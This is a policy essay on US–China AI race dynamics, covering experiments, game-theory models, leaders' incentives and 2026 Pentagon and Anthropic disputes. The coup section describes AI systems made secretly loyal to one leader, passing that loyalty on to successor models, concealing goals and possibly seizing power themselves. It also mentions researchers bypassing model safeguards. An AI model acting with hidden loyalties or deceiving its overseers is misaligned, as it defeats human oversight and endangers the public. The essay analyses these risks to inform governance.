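When imitation depends strongly on success, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At 90%, it is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The model therefore predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90%, but people often chose Unsafe even then. The model fits their choices better when imitation is mostly random, which weakens its explanation of why they behaved as they did.

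Copying also describes a large industry better than it describes two governments. Companies can observe dozens of competitors and imitate the successful ones. The United States and China have few previous AI races to learn from, and a state that caused a catastrophe might not get another chance.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared the human players with seven language models, several of them small versions built to be fast and cheap. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the paper's authors. Each language model played 30 two-player races, which produced 60 records of individual play. The comparison covers the first five rounds:

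| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, each starting with both players choosing Safe. The models played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model met a cautious opponent, and the models' low Unsafe rates might not last against an aggressive one.

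Language models may not understand the race. Pham and colleagues separately tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

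A government that used language models to simulate its rivals could therefore get a different answer by changing the model or the story. These results are a reason to distrust such simulations, and they provide little evidence of how human leaders would act.

### Simulation games with states and companies

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, is much closer to international politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play in all, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard design, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

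Each turn, the teams divide their research effort among different kinds of AI and choose up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's models. They may keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, using a set of rules and a good deal of personal judgement. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked on AI or AI governance, or was training to do so.

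Races usually developed. Company teams told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it a low priority in private. Teams generally formed two blocs along national lines, and spying was very common. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc seemed about to win, the other often used force to stop it deploying its system, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

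Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate. Governments usually had to impose cooperation on their companies, and deception was common even after the teams had agreed to slow down.

The evidence for these findings is thin, however. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided whether a treaty held or an advanced system was safe, so their own beliefs about AI could have influenced the outcomes they later reported. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

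Who played matters too. Groups usually heard about the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in the risks of AI. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often especially concerned about those risks. Of the games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. If the team playing China behaved aggressively, this may reflect what Western players expect of China more than how the Chinese government would act.

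### From players to governments

The race experiment and the simulation games can show that a dangerous race doesn't require unusually reckless people. In the experiment, players' choices depended more clearly on their opponents than on their own taste for risk. If governments behave similarly, replacing a bold leader with a cautious one may not be enough to stop a race.

Researchers can't use either kind of game to estimate how often a government would cut corners on safety. An online participant decides alone, within minutes, and loses a small payment if things go wrong. A government has advisers, rival departments and months to think, and its mistakes could kill its own citizens. These differences might make a government more careful, but officials might also hide bad news from their superiors, or a president might discount a danger that would appear only after the next election. Governments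 can also negotiate during a race, which players in the experiment couldn't do.

The games are more useful for testing explanations than for predicting numbers. An experiment could vary the loser's share of the prize and make each setback hurt both players. If people chose Unsafe just as often when the loser kept most of the prize, the models would be overstating the effect of enmity. Repeating the experiment with serving officials from both countries, and letting them talk between rounds, would show whether experience and communication change the result.

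## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

In the Armstrong model, states choose how careful to be but cannot choose to stop. Real governments could agree to hold back, and whether their agreement lasted would depend on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race anyway, so the agreement would need penalties. In a trust dilemma, each would hold back too, so the two sides would mainly need to convince each other that they would keep the agreement. Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles.

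### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries. Each can hold back (develop AI at a normal pace) or race (go faster by neglecting safety). The country that reaches AGI first gets a prize, and the other gets a smaller prize from adopting what the first has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below 0.5. If either races, both lose *c*, which represents the risks of loss of control, misuse and war.

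A country that races while its rival holds back raises its own chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (first prize − second prize) > *c*

and a trust dilemma if the cost is larger than that.

Suppose the prizes are 100 and 40, and *x* is 0.3. Racing alone then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 60, or 12, before the cost. The table shows what one country can expect:

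| Outcome | Cost of 8 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It races alone | 74 | 62 |
| Both race | 62 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 50 | 38 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 8, because racing alone is better than mutual restraint, but a trust dilemma at a cost of 20, because mutual restraint is then better.

Abraham and colleagues show what would make the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. They don't show that it is one, despite their report's title. They summarise the condition as whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but their formula favours restraint more than that suggests. In the example, coming first is worth 60 more than coming second, but racing raises the chance of winning by only 20 percentage points, an average gain of 12. A loss just above 12 is therefore enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. This loss is an average over good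 and bad outcomes, so a 1% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,200 already amounts to 12.

Another equally important assumption is that both countries face the full danger as soon as either races, even if the careful one wins. A country therefore can't reduce the danger by holding back alone, so racing is always the best response to a rival that races.

If instead the danger comes only from the winner's system, the game with the same prizes is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from a disaster is below about 17 and a trust dilemma when it is between 17 and 40. Above 40, each country does better by holding back even if its rival races, because it might still win and so prevent the disaster. The original version is closer to the truth if the loser goes on to deploy its own unsafe system, or if the race itself makes war more likely.

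### A race that lasts for years

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary AI.

Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI, which has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Until it arrives, a country earns 3 a year if both hold back, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. With a cost of 8, a country that had to choose one pace for good would still race. But the two countries could agree that if either ever raced, both would race from then on. A country that broke this agreement would have one good year followed by worse ones, for a total expected payoff of 83. Keeping the agreement would give it 97, so both countries would keep it.

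The threat of punishment works only if AGI is likely to be far enough away. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving each year, breaking the agreement is worth more (72.5) than keeping it (70.75). The chance is constant in the model, but in reality it would probably rise as research advanced. An agreement that had worked for years might therefore fail shortly before AGI arrived, when failure would be most dangerous. Each side must also be able to detect a breach in order to punish it.

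In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about repetition. In his basic game, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in the stable outcome each sabotages the other. He then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each addition makes the contest less stable.

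The difference may arise because the threat of punishment protects a country only if it can still punish after its rival has cheated. If sabotage or a new weapon could knock it out of the race, it might be unable to retaliate after the first breach. The two papers agree on what could make cooperation possible. When Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended, conditions for cooperation can appear, just as a high enough *c* produces a trust dilemma in the other model.

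### Why the wish to win might be a reason not to race

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a state would have to get through three dangers before it could benefit from winning the race.

A state leading the race to superintelligence would first have to avoid the kind of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from a state that falls behind. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. It might not attack if the project were secret, but hiding the data centres, energy use and researchers would be very hard. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Stopping spies from stealing the system would protect the lead but give rivals more reason to use force.

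The state would then have to keep control of the AI it had built. To get a decisive advantage, it would need a system that could defeat every other country's army and AI. This would probably require capabilities to rise extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Assuming that the winner gets a decisive advantage therefore makes winning more attractive, but it also implies a higher risk of losing control.

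Finally, the citizens of the winning state would have to keep control of their own government, which Fearon also doubts they could do. An American project to defend democracy could leave a company, an agency or a handful of officials with power that courts and elections could not check.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a trust dilemma. This is a good argument against people who expect AI to bring total dominance, because that view also implies extreme dangers. It is much weaker against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, since that person can consistently believe the dangers are smaller.

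The conclusion also depends on what states want. In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A United States that cares most about survival would therefore build. But if a reliable agreement cut the 20% to 5%, it would hold back, because it wanted superintelligence only for protection and building would now be the greater risk.

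A state that wanted to dominate others might race even if its rival were certain to hold back, because it would count winning as a gain in itself and could accept a 10% risk. The trust dilemma follows fairly directly if states want enough power to be safe, as Waltz described them, but if they want as much power as they can get, as Mearsheimer described them, the race may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

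### Changing one game into the other

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the racers' view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, and revise its payoffs in three steps. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so 4 doesn't mean twice as good as 2:

| Outcome for a state | The racers' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting dominance | After adding the gains from cooperation |
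|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They begin with the dangers because many racers expect technical research to make AI safe. Better methods for making AI systems pursue the intended goals would help stop those systems from seizing power. But people could still misuse an obedient system or start a war to prevent a rival from getting one. A series of rapid disruptions could overwhelm governments, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control of their own societies.

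A race would also make the technical research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. And testing that reveals a dangerous system does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Making a mutual race worse for both states doesn't take them out of the prisoner's dilemma, though. Each still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0).

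The later steps do change the game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that slightly better AI would bring dominance. A system at capability level 30 might let its owner overpower a rival at level 15 but not one close behind, so they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They also raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because rivals who cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. This assumes the cooperation works, and they don't estimate how likely that is.

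They could have reached the trust dilemma more directly by lowering the payoff of 4 at the beginning, because most of the dangers they describe also threaten a state that races alone.

Their tables imply that a state should race if its rival is certain to. They decline to draw that conclusion, partly because no rival is certain to race regardless of what the state does, and partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, the bottom two rows of the tables could be ranked in the wrong order.

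### Is catastrophe worse than defeat?

Roussel and colleagues turn that comparison into a number. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review, but its model allows for both kinds of dilemma. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the cost of loss of control. A state's expected utility is

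P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *s* is the chance that the state's own system is safe if it wins, and *r* is the same chance for its rival. This chance is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

When *W* is 1, losing safely is worth 0, and *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap in value between victory and defeat. A government that thinks extinction is no worse than subjection to its rival has a *C* of 0, the most extreme case the Armstrong model allows. The physicist Arthur Compton evidently had a *C* well above 0, because he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk an atomic test destroying the atmosphere.

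Whether a state pauses depends on two thresholds. It pauses in reply to a pause if

*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × P(lose) − 1

and in reply to a race if

*C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × P(lose) − 1

In both formulas, *s* is the safety of a state that races, and P(lose) is a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. *b* measures how much racing helps. It equals (1 − *s*) divided by the technological uncertainty, so racing helps less when luck matters more.

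For two equal rivals with an uncertainty of 0.2, *b* is 0.15 ÷ 0.2, or 0.75. A state that races alone then wins 68% of the time, and a state that pauses alone wins 32% of the time. If *W* is 1, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. These are one state's payoffs for three values of *C*:

| Outcome | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1.5 | *C* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
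| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| It pauses alone | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the middle one is a trust dilemma. In the right-hand column, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

Between the thresholds, a higher *C* also reduces how much trust a state needs. At a *C* of 1, a state should pause only if it is about 70% sure that its rival will. At 1.5 it needs to be about 30% sure, and at 2 only about 6%. Two governments that both feared a catastrophe more than defeat could therefore cooperate even if they trusted each other very little. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favors reassurance, proposing mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

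The thresholds also depend heavily on the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0.5, so that a safe loser still gets half the value of winning, they fall to about −0.12 and 0.58. *C* can't be negative in this model, so it is always above the lower threshold, and each state pauses whenever the other does. If *C* is above 0.58, each state pauses even if the other races.

A state might be able to reduce its losses from coming second without waiting for an agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the Roussel model, this would lower the American *W* and with it both American thresholds. It wouldn't lower China's, and if China saw the new defences as a threat, they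 could create another security dilemma.

### When one side is ahead

If one state has a clear lead, neither kind of dilemma may fit. Suppose the front-runner would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice, and everything else is as before, with *W* at 1. The thresholds now differ between the two:

- **Below a *C* of about 0.27,** both race.
- **Between 0.27 and 1.81,** the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.
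- **Above 1.81,** both pause.

Roussel and colleagues call the middle case "subversion". The front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to add danger by racing, while the laggard races because it will probably lose otherwise. More trust wouldn't help, since the laggard already expects the front-runner to pause and sees this as its chance to catch up.

This case may be the most relevant to the United States and China, because American models lead. But it applies only if China minds losing as much as the example assumes. If China's *W* is 0.5, its threshold for joining a pause falls from 1.81 to about 0.41.

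### How far to trust the thresholds

The 15% risk from racing is an estimate that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including results from more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. These surveys cover the risk from AI as a whole, but a government choosing between a race and a pause would need to know the extra risk from racing. The model sets the risk of pausing at zero, so it counts the full 15% as extra risk.

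The same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If risk and speed are set separately, the thresholds can change a lot. For example, if equal rivals gain as much speed as before but run only a 5% risk, with *W* at 1, the thresholds rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 4.3 and 9.6. A government that considered a catastrophe three times as bad as in the earlier trust dilemma would still be near the boundary of a prisoner's dilemma.

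Other simplifications in the game affect the prospects for a pause in different ways. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to leave less room for a pause, and uncertainty about who is ahead to leave more. They also consider a third choice, in which a state keeps developing superintelligence but spends more on safety, which might be better than both racing and pausing in some circumstances. Because their game has a single round, a state can't pause for a year, see what its rival does and then decide again.

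In the model, both states also agree on *C*. Suppose instead that one of two equal rivals puts it at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The less worried state races whatever its rival does, so the more worried one races too. Inspections and promises can't solve this, because the less worried state would race even if it trusted its rival completely. To stop racing, it would have to see the danger as greater.

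States are not single players either, because their companies have incentives of their own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of producing work faster than people can lower the cost of checking it. A firm can then profit by deploying AI whose work nobody has checked, while everyone shares the risk. Governments could sometimes solve this problem between firms with liability laws. But it means that two governments that sincerely wanted restraint would also have to restrain their own companies.

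### Disagreements that better numbers would not settle

The models differ partly because "holding back" means different things in them. In Abraham et al. and Roussel et al., both countries still develop AI, but more carefully, and one of them still wins, whereas in Katzke and Futerman, neither builds superintelligence.

If its rivals hold back, a state deciding whether to race only has to compare the gain from winning safely with the harm from a catastrophe, both measured from today's situation. If a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good, restraint is better once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 20%. That threshold falls to 5% if a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

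A rival that has stopped can't win, so defeat doesn't enter this calculation. If a government says it must race because defeat by China would be intolerable, that is a reason to doubt China's promises, but not a reason to race if China really stops. When cooperation means that both sides stop, fear of defeat raises the trust a state needs but doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It can do so when cooperation means that both sides keep building at a careful pace, because one of them will still lose.

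A complete halt would also change the results of Roussel and colleagues. If the rivals are equal, *W* is 1, and a state that stops can't win unless its rival stops too and the race later resumes, then stopping alone guarantees defeat without making the rival's system any safer. Racing is therefore always the better reply to a race, however large *C* is. If a mutual halt is worth 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, the threshold for joining one rises from 0.76 to about 2.33. The model is better evidence for slow and careful development than for the moratorium in the paper's title.

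People who agree on what restraint means, whose system creates the danger and whether states want safety or dominance may still disagree, mostly about how much racing improves the chance of winning, how much risk it adds and how bad defeat would be. Tests and experience could narrow some of these differences, but a government can't use tests to determine how much worse extinction is than defeat.

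Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters and polling. The evidence shows growing concern, but some of it covers only American public opinion, and the American government has since published a plan called "Winning the Race". The evidence also doesn't separate the chance of a catastrophe from its cost. Asking officials in both countries whether they would rather lose to the other side or run a 15% risk of extinction would come closer to measuring *C*.

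## How does a leader's wish for dominance shape the use of AI?

The race models assume each state has one set of preferences. In reality, a few people decide, and they may not want what is best for their country. A political leader may want to dominate other states, keep power at home, or both.

These aims often fit together, because success abroad can make a leader popular, but they can also conflict. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin had many of the Soviet Union's senior officers shot or imprisoned because he feared they might turn against him. This made him safer in Moscow but left the army short of experienced commanders when it invaded Finland in 1939 and when Germany attacked in 1941. A leader who fears a coup might likewise keep the best AI away from his generals, even if they would fight better with it.

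A short term of office can also put a leader's interests in conflict with the country's. Suppose a new AI system brings benefits worth 2 a year, but from its third year it has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that does 100 in damage. Over ten years, the country can expect benefits of 20 and damage of 40, so it should wait for a safer system. A president who has two years left and ignores everything after that would count benefits of 4 and no damage.

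Few presidents think quite like this, since most care about their party and their reputation. Trump's term ends in January 2029, whereas China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, so Xi is more likely to be in office when a hasty decision goes wrong. But an autocrat who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, so in a crisis he may look no further ahead than next month.

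A leader's personal stake can make a race more dangerous for both countries. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the front-runner has to take more risks when its rival has more "enmity", meaning that it minds losing more. If the trailing country's leader expects defeat to end his career, he might act on an enmity of 0.8 instead of 0.5. A front-runner with a lead of 0.2 would then have to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.25, even though neither country's people have any more at stake than before.

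### Holding power with fewer people

Even a dictator needs other people's cooperation. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials may leak plans and workers may strike. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check on a leader's power, because the leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that would obey.

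A leader who wants dominance could make AI systems loyal to a single person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The officials are in a hurry, so they have the robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. Some of the robots later carry out an illegal order.

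A developer could also hide a loyalty in an AI system. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until systems that control weapons had it too. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack into military systems or design weapons. The group might not need to defeat the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

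Forethought argues that rivalry with other states makes a coup more likely, because it gives governments a reason to automate their armed forces before anyone has checked whom the systems will obey. A leader may at first want obedient AI simply to get things done, and realize only later that he could use it to seize power.

One objection is that no such systems exist. Forethought accepts that they would have to be far more capable than today's AI, and a takeover by force might also require robots that can replace soldiers. A deeper problem is that a would-be dictator can't easily tell whom an AI system obeys. If he replaces 100,000 soldiers with machines, he depends on the engineers who trained them, and the machines could just as easily be secretly loyal to somebody else. The systems might also have goals of their own. Forethought grants that AI won't be loyal to leaders by default, and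 that a leader who used a deceptive system to take power might soon lose that power to the system.

This makes a coup riskier for the person attempting it but doesn't rule one out, since people have staged coups at great personal risk. It also shows who could still refuse to help. If a leader needs the cooperation of a few hundred engineers instead of an army, the rules those engineers build into the systems matter a great deal. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and developers to include terms in their government contracts that forbid help with coups.

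### "Speed wins"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the bluntest official case for putting speed ahead of caution in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He signed it on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda he issued that day, and he gave a speech about them on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). His stated aim is "Military AI Dominance". He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

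Hegseth doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean how well a system pursues the goals its makers intended, and the technology site The Decoder reads the sentence that way. A Pentagon official might conceivably take it to mean agreement among offices. Either way, he gives no estimate of the risks he is comparing.

Hegseth orders the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion when it chooses suppliers. He lists testing and certification among the processes that can block progress, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials will rank AI projects by speed and impact. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

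The 30-day clock starts only once a model is public, so the rule doesn't directly push developers to release models sooner. It mainly reduces the time the Pentagon has for its own checks. Certification currently takes more than a year in some cases, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Some of that time probably goes to unnecessary paperwork. But the article also argues that the armed forces need a model tested for the task more than they need the latest one.

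The department has moved quickly. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of the three million people Hegseth wants it to serve. Users rely on it for everything from office work to planning combat operations. The total doesn't show how many of them could produce a bad list of targets, a much more serious mistake than a bad meeting summary.

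Hegseth also writes that the American military already leads its adversaries in adopting AI. In the Armstrong model, a bigger lead lets the front-runner be more careful, so the lead is a reason to accept less risk rather than more. Hegseth may think the lead is fragile or the danger is small. A concern for security could produce the same policy without any wish to dominate, because even a defensive army may lose more soldiers if it adopts useful weapons late. Commercial motives explain less of the policy, since the memo makes heavy demands on suppliers.

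### The dispute with Anthropic

One of those demands led to a public fight. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and says it was the first leading developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

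Amodei considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thinks current AI is too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but he doesn't rule them out permanently. He says the department turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. It also threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

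According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides agreed on much of what the military should do and mostly disagreed about who should decide. Scientific American reports that other developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, agreed to loosen their safeguards for work on the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

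Hegseth announced the designation at the end of February and made it formal on 3 March. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. They wrote that the legal test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law doesn't treat openly declared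 restrictions as a supply chain risk.

The full appeals court could still rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged it not to, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

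The administration's wish for authority over suppliers explains the episode better than its wish to win a race against China. If it had cared only about speed, expelling a model that its own staff already used would have been an odd choice. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point to the court in October, when they noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cyber capabilities. They also warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. Security is part of the wish for authority, because no army wants a supplier that might veto a mission, but the Pentagon could have met this concern by ending the contract. The designation goes further and bars the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude in their work for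 the department. Commercial motives explain very little, since Anthropic was risking business by refusing.

The ruling could weaken one of the protections that Forethought recommends, because a developer that restricts what its AI will do for the government now risks being blacklisted. But a company that decides which orders a military system obeys also has dangerous power, and Forethought counts the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

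### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last created one, for space, in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command should start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). Each armed service will also set up its own component, Myers and Tucker reported two weeks after the announcement in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

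An interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together in short development cycles. They will test systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat reveals problems that no test range can reproduce, but mistakes there may harm soldiers and civilians.

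A wish for security explains this decision at least as well as a wish for dominance. Drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, The Korea Times reports, and Ukraine turned to them because it was outgunned, not to dominate anyone. A command devoted to cheap drones also has little to do with who builds superintelligence first. Drone makers will profit from the plan and so have a reason to support it, but Hegseth argues for it on military grounds.

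China's armed forces seem to want the same speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. He fears that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. Trump and Xi reportedly endorsed that principle in Shenzhen without writing it down. Liao is one analyst, and Beijing publishes too little for outsiders to judge how much risk it accepts.

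Xi may also have domestic reasons to care how the army uses AI. He has removed many senior officers since 2023, mostly over alleged corruption. If he distrusts his generals, he may prefer systems that carry out orders from the centre to ones that let local commanders act quickly on their own.

### Keeping AI from others

A government can also seek dominance by limiting who uses AI. American controls on chip exports slow China's research and restrict its deployment of AI, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of its models.

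Either a wish for dominance or a concern for security could explain the controls. A government that worried only about Chinese weapons might still ban sales of advanced chips for any purpose, because it couldn't check how buyers used them. The effectiveness of the controls is disputed. The Cipher Brief's article claims that Chinese models are now only two or three months behind and that the controls haven't slowed the spread of AI in China. Most recent estimates put the gap at four to eight months.

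Commerce better explains why Washington has made exceptions. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, no longer its best, to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. VOA was still describing licensed H200 sales about a year later. Suppose a sale is worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China. A government that cared only about its lead would refuse unless it expected China to gain even more by building its own chips, but a government that also wanted the money might accept.

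### The suspension of June 2026

The US government briefly restricted finished models too. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

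A flaw in the models' safeguards reportedly triggered the export controls. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by every leading developer, LBC (2026) reported.

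On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic began supplying it to American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

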